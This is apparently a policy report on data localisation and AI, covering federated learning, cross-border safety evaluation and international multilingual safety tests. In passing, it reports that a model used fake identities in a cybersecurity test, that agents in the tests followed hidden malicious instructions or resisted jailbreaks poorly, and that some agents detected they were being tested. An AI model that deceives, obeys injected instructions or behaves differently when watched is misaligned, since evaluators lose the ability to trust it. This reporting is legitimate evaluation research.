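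Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants companies to choose between Chinese clients and American government contracts. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) objected in *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) that Mercor earned only about 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026. That figure also supports McCaul's position, since a company that earns so little from China would lose little by leaving. Mercor seems to expect more from China, though. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia to win more clients, including Chinese model developers.

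Its competitor Scale AI takes the opposite position. Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, says Scale does not sell data to Chinese laboratories and has turned down revenue as a result. Scale also works for the US military and would gain if the government held its competitors to the same policy.

A ban on selling training data to Chinese developers would probably slow them for a while. Forbes reported that ready-made data save them time testing ways to train their models. But China has plenty of programmers, doctors and lawyers who could write similar tasks, and companies in other countries could sell them. China's limits on rare earth exports led Japanese companies to innovate around them, and a ban might likewise lead China's data companies to innovate. Because a vendor can sell the same tasks to many customers, a ban would also cost the United States income without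 leaving any more data for American developers.

American policy on incoming data is very different. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* proposes that the United States use its agreements with other countries to protect transfers of foreign data to America, expressly for training AI. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) finds that American trade officials are paying far more attention to data localisation. The government's 2025 report on foreign trade barriers listed it as a problem under 12 countries and never used the term "sovereign cloud", but Geist describes a sharp change in the 2026 edition. He argues that the United States uses trade pressure against countries that try to put their data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act.

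The American rule names six governments it considers hostile and lets data go everywhere else, whereas a strict localisation law restricts transfers to allies and enemies alike. But the Indonesian government could still reasonably conclude that the United States also regards some data as too valuable to let go. China may treat its models the same way, since the House committees say it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

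### Training one model across three hospitals

Developers can sometimes train on data without moving them. In federated learning, each site trains a copy of the same model on its own records and shares only the updated model parameters. Researchers at Google, led by Brendan McMahan, introduced the standard method in 2017.

Suppose hospitals in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lyon want a model that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, but none may send its scans abroad. They have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 scans respectively, and a coordinating server sends each hospital the same starting model. A model consists of millions of numbers, called parameters, that determine its answers. One of these parameters starts at 0.50.

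Each hospital then trains its copy on its own scans, which changes the parameter by a different amount in each place. The hospitals send the new values to the server, which averages them, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of scans:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n is a hospital's number of scans and w is its new value for the parameter.

| Hospital | Scans | Share of all scans | New value | Share × value |
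|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.336 |
| Nairobi | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.141 |
| Lyon | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.0 | | 0.547 |

The server does the same for every other parameter, sends the averaged model back and starts another round. After perhaps a hundred rounds, all three hospitals have a model trained on 10,000 scans, though no scan has left the hospital that took it.

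If each hospital takes only one training step per round, using all its scans, the method gives exactly the same result as pooling the scans. Each step subtracts a fixed rate r times the slope g from a parameter, where the slope measures how the error changes as the parameter changes. With pooled scans, the slope is the weighted average of the hospitals' slopes, so the parameter becomes 0.50 − r(0.6g₁ + 0.3g₂ + 0.1g₃). Averaging the hospitals' separate results (0.50 − rg₁ and so on) with the same weights gives the same number.

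But this requires an exchange after every step, and training can take many thousands of steps. McMahan and colleagues let each site take many steps before sharing, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100. Between exchanges, however, each hospital's copy of the model adapts to its own patients. Lyon's value of 0.70 may suit its patients much better than the average of 0.547. The more the hospitals' patients differ, the further the averaged model can end up from one trained on pooled scans.

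In practice, federated training can cause little loss of quality. In 2020, Micah Sheller and colleagues reported that a federated model trained on scans from ten institutions to outline brain tumours reached 99% of the quality of one trained on pooled data. In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues extended the work to 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain cancer. Their model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons can target 33% better than a model trained on public data. For a rare disease, comparing a federated model with one a developer could train without the hospitals' help may be more important than comparing it with one trained on pooled data.

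Lyon has the fewest scans, so it would gain most from taking part but have the least influence on the shared model. It can make up for much of this by training the finished model a little further on its own patients. If the three sites counted equally, the parameter would be about 0.577, closer to Lyon's value, but each scan in Lyon would then count six times as much as one in Jakarta.

### What federated learning costs and what it can leak

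A model with 100 million parameters takes up about 400 megabytes. If the three hospitals each download and upload it once per round, a hundred rounds move 240 gigabytes, which any decent internet connection can handle. India's Sarvam 105B, a large language model, has about a thousand times as many parameters and takes up around 210 gigabytes even in a compact format. Each hospital would also need an expensive cluster of chips to train it. The hospitals can instead train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model unchanged. An add-on with 1% of Sarvam's parameters would take up about 2 gigabytes.

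Staff time may cost more than equipment. The hospitals must label their scans the same way, run compatible software and keep it secure, and each training round takes as long as the slowest hospital needs. The coordinator also cannot look at the scans, so it may not notice if one hospital's labels are wrong or if someone there is sabotaging the model.

Keeping the scans local does not guarantee patients' privacy, because what a hospital shares depends on the scans it trained on. If Lyon trained on a single scan and sent the server the resulting change to the model, the server could search for an image that would produce the same change. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and text from shared updates in this way. Reconstruction gets much harder as each update reflects more scans and more training steps. But an outsider may still be able to work out whether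 a particular patient's scan was in the training set, which in a tuberculosis study could reveal a diagnosis.

Hospitals can hide their individual updates from the server. Jakarta and Nairobi, for example, could agree on a secret random number, which Jakarta adds to its update and Nairobi subtracts from its own. The server then sees two meaningless figures, but the random number cancels when the server adds them together. Practical systems do this between every pair of sites and still work if a site drops out. This hides each hospital's update from the server, but the finished model may still reveal something about patients. To reduce this risk, the hospitals can limit how much any one scan changes the model and add random noise to the updates. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups of patients, whose signal is already the weakest.

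### Joining parts that each owner trained

Federated learning needs all the sites to cooperate for many rounds, and once a model has been trained on a hospital's scans, their influence is hard to remove. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, describes a method that avoids both problems for language models. The method uses a "mixture of experts", a model made of several parts with a "router" that selects which of them process each piece of text.

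Normally a developer trains all parts of a model together on one dataset. With FlexOlmo, the developer first trains a general part on public text. Each data owner then separately trains another part, called an expert, on data that nobody else sees, and hands over only the finished expert. The developer adds the experts to the model without training them together. A bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Hanoi could therefore contribute months apart, without exchanging updates during training.

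Combining the public part with the owners' experts improved results by an average of 41% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 30 to about 42. The combined model did 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. It also beat a standard mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computing and no restrictions on its data. This last result matters most for the argument about localisation, because it suggests that separating the data need not make a model worse. The researchers tested the method at a modest scale by the standards of the leading laboratories, so it is less clear whether it would work as well in the largest models.

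Data owners can also withdraw after training. If a government revoked permission to use the hospital's records, the developer could remove the expert trained on them, and the rest of the model would still work without further training. A user with no licence for the bank's data could run the model without the bank's expert. These controls only work while the developer runs the model or everyone cooperates, because nobody can take back an expert that others have already downloaded.

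With FlexOlmo, each owner still needs the chips and engineers to train an expert, which favours banks in Mumbai over clinics in rural Kenya. A government that wanted to include the clinics could pay for a shared national facility. An expert may also have memorised some of the records it was trained on, so sharing the expert may share parts of those records, even though FlexOlmo keeps the records themselves in place.

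### Computing in sealed hardware

Some processors can keep data encrypted in memory while working on them, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read the data. The chip can also issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A hospital could check this statement before releasing the key that decrypts its scans.

A sealed machine solves a problem of trust between a hospital and a foreign developer. The developer may not want to give the hospital a copy of its best model, and the hospital may not want to show the developer its scans. They can instead send the encrypted model and scans to the machine, which trains the model and releases only the result. Large AI models run almost as fast on recent sealed chips as on ordinary ones. The result should match that of pooled training, because there is no need to average different copies of the model.

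If the machine is in Virginia, Indonesian scans have left Indonesia, even if they are encrypted. If it is in Jakarta, the scans stay in the country and the foreign model is sent there, but this requires a local data centre with suitable chips. Everyone must also trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly defeated the chips' protections when they could physically tamper with a machine.

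### Does the law accept these methods?

Training a model where the records are stored clearly meets the core of most localisation rules. An Indian payment firm that trained a fraud model on its own servers would still hold every transaction record in India, as the central bank requires, and an Indonesian ministry would still be processing its data in the country. Whether the model updates can then be sent abroad depends on the law, and no regulator seems to have ruled in general that a site which shares only these updates has kept its data at home.

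The American rule's chatbot example concerns a finished product, but the same reasoning could apply to an American hospital that shares model updates with a Chinese partner when it knows, or should know, that the partner could recover patients' records from them. Encryption would not avoid the rule, which covers sensitive data even when they are encrypted or stripped of names.

The European Union's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, developers must show that attempts to extract personal data from it are very unlikely to succeed. If they cannot, the model's parameters may be personal data, and sending them abroad would then require one of the GDPR's safeguards, which a hospital in Lyon can usually arrange.

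China's rules are less clear because they define "important data" so broadly that a hospital in Shanghai could not be sure that model updates sent to a server in Singapore fell outside the law. India's coming rule on traffic data could create similar uncertainty for large data handlers.

Australia's law on electronic health records offers an easier route because it exempts information that is neither personal nor identifying. Model updates that combine data from thousands of patients, with each hospital's contribution hidden and some noise added, have a good chance of qualifying. An update from one small clinic without these protections probably would not qualify.

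## Do localisation rules make it harder to check that AI is safe?

Localisation rules make some kinds of safety check harder. They rarely affect a tester who writes her own questions, sends them to a model and scores the answers, because this moves nobody's records across a border. They matter when she wants to know what happened after people began using the model, because usage logs and incident records contain data that the rules cover. But no published case seems to show a localisation rule stopping a safety evaluation, an incident report or a warning, so the harm is mostly foreseen rather than observed. The best-documented obstruction of outside testing in 2026 came from the American government's control over American models.

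### What an evaluator needs

Suppose a bank in Mumbai uses an AI agent to handle payment complaints, and the agent starts refunding the wrong customers. An evaluator in London wants to know whether the same model could fail this way at British banks. She needs access to the model, usage logs, incident records and realistic test data, and the right to send her results to London.

She can probably get access to the model. If it is open-weight, she can download it, and if not, she can send it invented complaints over the internet like any other customer. Localisation would hinder her only if she wanted to look deeper at a model developed under strict localisation rules. In China, for example, opening a file covered by the rules from abroad counts as exporting it, so she might need official permission to examine training data stored there.

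The usage logs are harder to get. They would show what the customers wrote and what the agent did at each step, but they include payment details, which must stay in India under the Indian central bank's rule. The customers' bank could remove the names, amounts and account numbers before sending the logs to London. That might be enough, unless the agent went wrong because it confused two similar names or account numbers.

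Incident records contain much of the same information, and Indian firms need the central bank's approval to share payment data with an overseas regulator. India's data protection rules will add another restriction. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a firm sending personal data abroad must meet any requirement the government sets about making the data available to a foreign state or its agencies. This could apply if the evaluator worked for the British government.

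A company can usually warn a developer abroad about a fault even when it cannot send the records. The bank, for example, can tell the developer that the agent refunds the wrong person when two customers share a surname, and the developer can reproduce the fault with invented customers. This works once somebody in Mumbai has understood the cause. If nobody has, the developer's engineers may be best able to find it, but they cannot see the original records.

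Localisation can also make a test less realistic. The evaluator can invent complaints, but she may not know how people in Mumbai mix Hindi and English or abbreviate the names of their banks. Real complaints would be better test material, but those that include payment records have to stay in India.

Her results should be the easiest thing to send home, because a score or a written conclusion normally contains no personal data. China may again be an exception, because a report on how an AI system fails at a power company might count as "important data".

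### What auditors say about the law

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts to check the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, with secure access to non-public information. They warn in a footnote that localisation requirements and limits on data transfers can legally prevent foreign auditors from accessing a country's AI systems remotely.

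Their first example is China's Cybersecurity Law, with rules on local storage and official approval for transfers. The other is the United States, where export controls and reviews of foreign investment can block deals that would give "countries of concern" access to AI-related data and technology. The American measures would obstruct a Chinese auditor just as much, although they are not localisation rules.

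Brundage and colleagues do not describe an audit that either country's law stopped. They know of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release, but they suggest several reasons besides the law, including language barriers, unfamiliar corporate cultures and political rivalry. Testers can still examine Chinese open-weight models after release, as the US government's testing centre did with DeepSeek's.

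Auditors struggle to get access to AI systems even where no localisation rule applies. Brundage and colleagues report that developers rarely, if ever, let evaluators see training data, the inner workings of models or even basic documentation. Evaluators typically get a few weeks at most, sometimes only days, and probably only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full-time. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems built from several components, found that nearly 75% were internal and suggests that insiders' access may be the reason. It also reports that weak enforcement makes even the GDPR's access rights difficult to use. Repealing every localisation law would therefore leave most of these problems in place.

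### When governments have got in the way

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered a leading developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*. The department had heard of a way to get past the models' safeguards. The developer, Anthropic, turned off both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. During this temporary restriction, evaluators of any nationality who used the models as ordinary customers could not test them.

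Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lost early access to new ones in September. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In July, AISI had reported that the earlier Mythos 5 used fake identities in a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not explain its decision or link it to that finding (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency*, 2026). Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get OpenAI's new models either.

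A likely explanation appeared in October, when The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had now dropped the request. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so it did not lack skill, but it depended on access to models that another government could tell developers to withhold.

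These cases had nothing to do with where data was stored, and they are more serious than anything on record about localisation. Still, the lack of documented cases involving localisation is only weak evidence that it does no harm. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, so the public may never hear of a refusal. An auditor who expects a Chinese firm to refuse may not ask, and an engineer who cannot see a foreign log may never learn that it contained a warning.

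### The case for local control

Supporters of localisation can also cite the British example. If another government can cut off a country's testers, that country has good reason to keep its own records, test data and evaluators.

Regulators can get records more easily when the records are kept in the country. China's 2023 rules on generative AI provide for inspections and security assessments and require developers to document their systems and data, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

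Regulators can also put pressure on a foreign company that stores its records elsewhere. After the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, authorities in at least 12 European countries opened investigations, partly because it was sending users' data to China. South Korea's privacy regulator obtained the company's cooperation, and the service resumed within ten weeks, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). The regulator had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to serve South Koreans. A small country has less leverage, so it may gain more from having the records on its territory, provided the company does not leave.

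A country might also want a national test set that developers never see, because a model that has trained on the questions can score well without becoming any safer. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's data.

Storing test questions inside the country protects them only until somebody uses them. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there. They stay secret only if the model runs on machines the developer cannot see into, which is easy to arrange for an open-weight model and difficult for the most advanced ones. The owner of a test set can also keep it secret without a localisation law, as exam boards do with their papers. A rule requiring developers to make their models available for testing inside the country would protect the questions better than a localisation law.

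National evaluators are not necessarily independent, and a government that can demand every record can also withhold its findings. According to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026), the American testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports.

### Testing in many languages

National evaluators can contribute most where a model behaves differently in their own language. The main evidence comes from joint tests by government institutes in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has since refocused on the science of testing and is now called the International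 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The network has published three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which Singapore led. It covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

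The institutes took up to 699 English prompts from existing tests and translated them into the other nine languages, with native speakers checking the translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, meaning attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on these prompts. Another model and people who knew the language each judged whether the answers were acceptable, and the human judgment was used when the two disagreed.

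On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, though within about 10–15%. Privacy results, however, were worse in English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Kiswahili the two models' scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points in a single category, so which model a Kenyan clinic chooses could matter more than the average gap between Kiswahili and English.

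The automated judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. A developer that relied on such a judge would overestimate its model's safety in those languages.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate set on cybersecurity. In the fraud and leak tests, each agent was given 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were harmless but either contained a hidden malicious instruction or were easy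 to carry out carelessly.

| | Second exercise | Third exercise (fraud and leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| What the institutes tested | Answers to prompts | Agents' actions with simulated tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average safe results for the two models | 85% and 74% | 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between human and automated judges | Up to 19% | 15–41% |

The exercises used different models and tasks, so the fall in scores does not measure exactly how much more dangerous agents are. Some failures were also due to incompetence. In English, the agents could not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and the institutes counted some of these incomplete tasks as failures.

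The third exercise found no consistent ranking of languages. English came out slightly ahead overall, but only because one of the two agents did better in it. A score of 40% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences may be due to chance. *MAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, has about five times as many tasks (805 in each of 12 languages), though only some test security. The automated judges again did worst in particular languages, this time Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

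Both exercises avoided the problem of localisation because the institutes exchanged only translated test questions, models' answers and their own judgements, but this made the tests somewhat less realistic. A simulated tool for searching the software site GitHub did not accept the commands that people normally use, and a few agents detected that they were in a simulation. An agent that detects a test may behave differently outside it. Records of real use would make better tests, but localisation rules tend to keep them in the country.

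### Who runs the tests

A country can contribute a lot to a test without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to identify what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute judged Kiswahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks, with tools, for the third, but the reports do not record it running a model in either.

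Canada's institute has no documented model runs either, so poverty is not the whole explanation. It is also unclear from the reports whether the two countries wanted a different role. Still, the division of work affected the testing. Kenya added local kinds of fraud to the test, but the scoring methods came from Singapore, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable. India is not a member of the network, so no Indian institute helped to judge Hindi or Telugu.

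Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects. In one, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who designed the test and analysed the results. The whole evaluation ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, so the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional support and authority over the work more than they lacked computing power.

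A rule keeping the scans in Africa might have forced the researchers to work there with local partners, as a supporter of localisation could argue, but it might equally have led them to test the model on European scans alone, and then nobody would have known how it performed on African patients. Two other projects suggest a more direct way to build the capacity. SAfriSenti, a South African study of how well models detect sentiment in text, used the universities' own computers and some rented ones, with no outside funding. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, needed only about 20 hours of grant-funded chip time to study speech recognition. Both teams controlled how their tests were designed and run, without needing a ban on sending data abroad.

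### Tests that follow different laws

Countries can also disagree about what a safe answer is. One of the prompts that the Canadian institute translated into Cantonese for the second exercise tested whether a model would help somebody infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what its writers intended.

A newer benchmark takes such legal differences into account in its marking. In *EADC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to write more than 4,435 questions based on four EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, and nine Chinese laws and guidelines. The Chinese documents cover subjects including personal information, generative AI, recommendation algorithms and the protection of children online.

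Each question comes with points that a good answer must include and points it must not. The share of required points covered counts for 60% of the score, and the share of forbidden points avoided counts for 40%. An answer that covers three of five required points and makes one of four forbidden ones scores 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 75 = 66 out of 100.

GPT 5.5 scored 79 and the three human experts averaged 73 on a small sample of the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and Mistral Medium 3.5, a French one, scored 33 and 32. A model's country of origin therefore seems to matter less than how well it spots legal risks. But another AI model marked the answers, and the 200-word limit may have hurt some of the tested models more than others.

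Tests of whether a model is safe could give different results under Chinese and EU law. Zhang and colleagues say that EU law stresses individual rights, transparency and the prevention of harm, while Chinese law gives more weight to national security, public order and control of content. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a political protest, a Chinese evaluator might mark the refusal as correct and a European one might mark it as a failure to inform. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two legal systems, so their results cannot show that a model passes under one and fails under the other.

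Localisation could make this divergence harder to notice, though it does not cause it. If each country tests on records that the others are not allowed to see, a foreign reader cannot easily tell whether a low score comes from a worse model, harder questions or a different idea of safety.

### Can evaluators travel to the data?

The evaluator in London could fly to Mumbai and read the bank's logs there. If she left with only her conclusions, she would export none of the logs. Companies already let financial auditors and potential buyers read sensitive documents under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar visits for AI, in which only some of the audit team see the most sensitive material.

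Some evaluators want a permanent place inside AI companies. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on all leading developers to host independent evaluators, who would examine serious incidents as well as models. Their conditions include that AI companies do not own the evaluators' organisations or make payment depend on the findings, and that evaluators have full control over what they write. Embedded evaluators could study logs that cannot leave the company's premises.

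Travel does not solve every legal problem. The American order of June 2026 concerned foreign nationals, so a British evaluator in San Francisco would presumably have lost access too. A visitor to Shanghai might still need permission to take her notes home if they contained important data. Visits are also expensive, and an evaluator who has to visit 30 countries to check one model will probably skip most of them.

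Countries could instead accept each other's inspections. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in several countries can use a single audit of a manufacturer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites research finding that the programme gives regulators full access to the systems they audit. A similar scheme for AI would let an Indian auditor read Indian logs on behalf of British and Japanese regulators. Those regulators would have to trust the auditor, which is easier between India and Japan than between China and the United States.

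With a remote query, nobody has to travel. The evaluator writes a program that counts, for example, how often the agent refunded the wrong person, and the bank runs it on its own servers and sends back only the total. The bank has to check the questions as well as the answers. If the evaluator asks how many of 412 customers received a wrong refund, then asks the same about 411 of them, the difference shows whether the remaining customer received one. A sensible bank would refuse questions about very small groups or groups that are almost identical.

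The simplest arrangement is for each country to run the same test on its own data. For example, the hospitals in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lyon that trained a tuberculosis model together could each run it on scans of patients with confirmed tuberculosis and report how many cases it missed.

| Hospital | Confirmed cases | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Nairobi | 300 | 45 | 15% |
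| Lyon | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All three | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The combined result is the same as one evaluator would have found with all 1,000 scans in one place, because adding up the separate counts gives the same total. Testing is simpler in this respect than federated learning, which needs many rounds of exchange and can lose accuracy. The separate figures also show that the model misses cases three times as often in Nairobi as in the other cities.

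Each hospital must run the model itself to keep its scans from travelling to the developer's servers. The hospitals also have to agree on what counts as a confirmed case and use the same version and settings of the model. The institutes' network is working on similar agreements for AI tests in general. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first shared guidance, completed in July, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and recording what evaluators did. The methods can be public even if some test questions stay secret. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding material that could help someone build a weapon or let developers train on the test.

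Counts can show that the model fails more often in Nairobi, but not why. The cause might be an older X-ray machine, a different mix of other lung diseases or wrong labels on the scans. To find out, someone has to look at the 45 missed cases. If the scans cannot leave Kenya, that has to be someone in Kenya who knows how to investigate an AI model.

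## Which rules could secure the benefits at a lower cost?

A government needs a different rule to let its regulators read certain records than to protect patients or earn money from data. Much of the cost of localisation comes from applying one strict rule to all these aims. Most countries could do better by combining several lower-cost rules with an exemption for AI safety work. No country seems to have tried the whole combination, so the evidence for it comes from its individual parts.

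### Five designs

A country can limit localisation to a few sensitive kinds of data, such as tax files, defence records or national health records. Most firms hold none of these and so pay nothing. The World Bank criticises the alternative, localising all data, because it is costly for individuals and small firms and does not by itself make anyone accountable for misusing data. The list of sensitive data is hard to write, because one vague item, such as China's "important data", can make a short list cost as much as a long one.

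Requiring a domestic copy of data while letting the data leave the country costs an economy almost nothing, according to the OECD and WTO simulation. A bank supervisor can read the copy without asking another country for help. The rule does not strengthen a country's bargaining position, because the foreign developer still gets the data. The extra copy also has to be protected from theft.

Letting data leave a country under set conditions protects people best, provided someone enforces the conditions. In October 2025 Indonesia still had no working data protection authority and had not published a test for deciding which countries protect data adequately. *Between Trade and Trust* (Rianto, 2025) therefore recommends relying on contracts until Indonesia has both.

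The European Union has also won concessions from the United States by setting conditions on data transfers. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, because American surveillance was excessive and Europeans had no effective legal remedy. Under the 2023 replacement, American firms certify that they follow set privacy rules, the US Federal Trade Commission enforces the rules, and a special American court reviews complaints about surveillance. The EU can suspend the arrangement if the United States breaks its promises. A small country that threatened to stop transfers would have far less influence. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic have also faced the risk that a court will remove the legal basis for their transfers.

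Small countries could pool their data and computing power. *AI's Political Impact* recommends coalitions of this kind to increase developing countries' bargaining power. Pooling could also cut costs. If ten countries with 1,000 business customers each shared a data centre that costs $10 million a year, instead of each building its own, each customer's annual bill would fall from $10,000 to $1,000. Pooling also suits languages that cross borders. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria, Niger and their neighbours, and strict national rules would leave each country with only part of the recordings.

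Existing regional frameworks coordinate rules more than they pool resources. Digital economy ministers from West and Central Africa adopted the Cotonou Declaration. The World Bank supports it as a way to align the countries' goals and regulations over time, and adds that common standards for public procurement would let them shape markets together. The African Union's 2022 data policy framework encourages data flows between members under common safeguards. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has published model contract clauses that firms can use for data transfers between members, and its governments have negotiated a wider Digital Economy Framework Agreement.

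Singapore alone funds SEA-LION, a regional AI project that produces open-weight models trained on South-East Asia's languages. The developers of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI built one version on top of it. Indonesia got a better starting point from its neighbour's public spending, and neither country had to keep its data at home. A shared data centre would be harder to arrange, because the host country could cut off the others in a dispute. Regional partnerships can break down, as when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left West Africa's main economic bloc in January 2025.

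A government can also license a dataset for export in return for money, computing time, training for local staff or use of the finished model. Suppose a developer trains a tuberculosis model on a country's chest X-rays and sells it abroad for $2 a scan. If the country's public clinics read 400,000 scans a year, free use is worth $800,000 a year to them. If running the model costs 5 cents a scan, free use costs the developer only $20,000 a year, plus any sales it would otherwise have made to the clinics. Free use can therefore be worth far more to the country than it costs the developer, particularly if the clinics could never have afforded the full price.

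| Design | Cost | Local AI capacity | Privacy | Access for safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localise a few sensitive kinds of data | Low overall, high for the firms that hold those data | Some business for local firms that run models on the records | Better protection from foreign courts if a domestic company runs the servers, none from the country's own police | Poor for those records, unless the law has an exemption |
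| Keep a copy at home and allow transfer | Very low, except for records that change constantly | Almost none | Slightly worse, because there is another copy to protect | Good for evaluators at home and abroad |
| Conditional transfer | Mostly legal work, which is hardest on small firms | Almost none | Best, if a regulator enforces the conditions | Good once contracts are in place, poor if each transfer needs official permission |
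| Regional pools | Lower per user, but slow to negotiate | Best for small countries, if members pay for chips and staff | Only as good as in the most careless member | Good within the region; outsiders need an agreement |
| Export on terms | Low for most firms, high for whoever negotiates | Depends on what the country asks for | Poor if the data leave, better if developers train on them in place | Good if the contract gives the country the right to test the model |

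The lower-cost rules do little for local AI capacity, so governments have to fund it directly, alone or with their neighbours. Licensing data could help pay for it, but only for datasets that developers cannot easily replace.

### What Indonesia got for its bird flu samples

The closest precedent for trading access for benefits concerns flu viruses. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (2007), laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) had analysed samples of new flu viruses, mostly from Asia, each year for about 50 years. Countries sent the samples free of charge, and drug companies could get them free to make vaccines.

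In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied, and WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that had supplied the viruses. The virologist Malik Peiris recalled in *One world, one health*, a 2017 interview, that the vaccine was too expensive for Indonesia.

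Indonesia argued that the samples were its sovereign property, and no treaty required countries to send them. Indonesia also relied on the UN's biodiversity convention, which lets a country control access to its genetic resources and ask for benefits in return. Fidler thinks the convention is a poor fit because it was meant for resources that people conserve and cultivate, whereas the virus had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to get rid of it. This objection is weaker for data, since a hospital pays staff to take and label its scans. But patients also have a claim on scans of their own bodies, so a government that sells access to the scans cannot treat them simply as state property.

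Indonesia's refusal to share its bird flu samples was dangerous. The virus had hit the country hard, and without the samples scientists elsewhere could not follow how it was changing there or keep tests and vaccines up to date. If it had begun to spread easily between people in those months, the world would have noticed later, and Indonesians would probably have been among the first to die. The refusal worked partly because this did not happen.

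Other countries quickly offered some help, but not enough. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give $18 million to six developing countries, including Indonesia, to help them make and stockpile vaccines. In May WHO's members passed a resolution that recognised states' sovereign right over their biological resources and asked WHO to set up a vaccine stockpile and draft standard terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September. Three years later the members had agreed on a stockpile but not on the terms for sharing viruses, according to *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010). By then the 2009 swine flu pandemic had raised the same worry about who would get vaccines.

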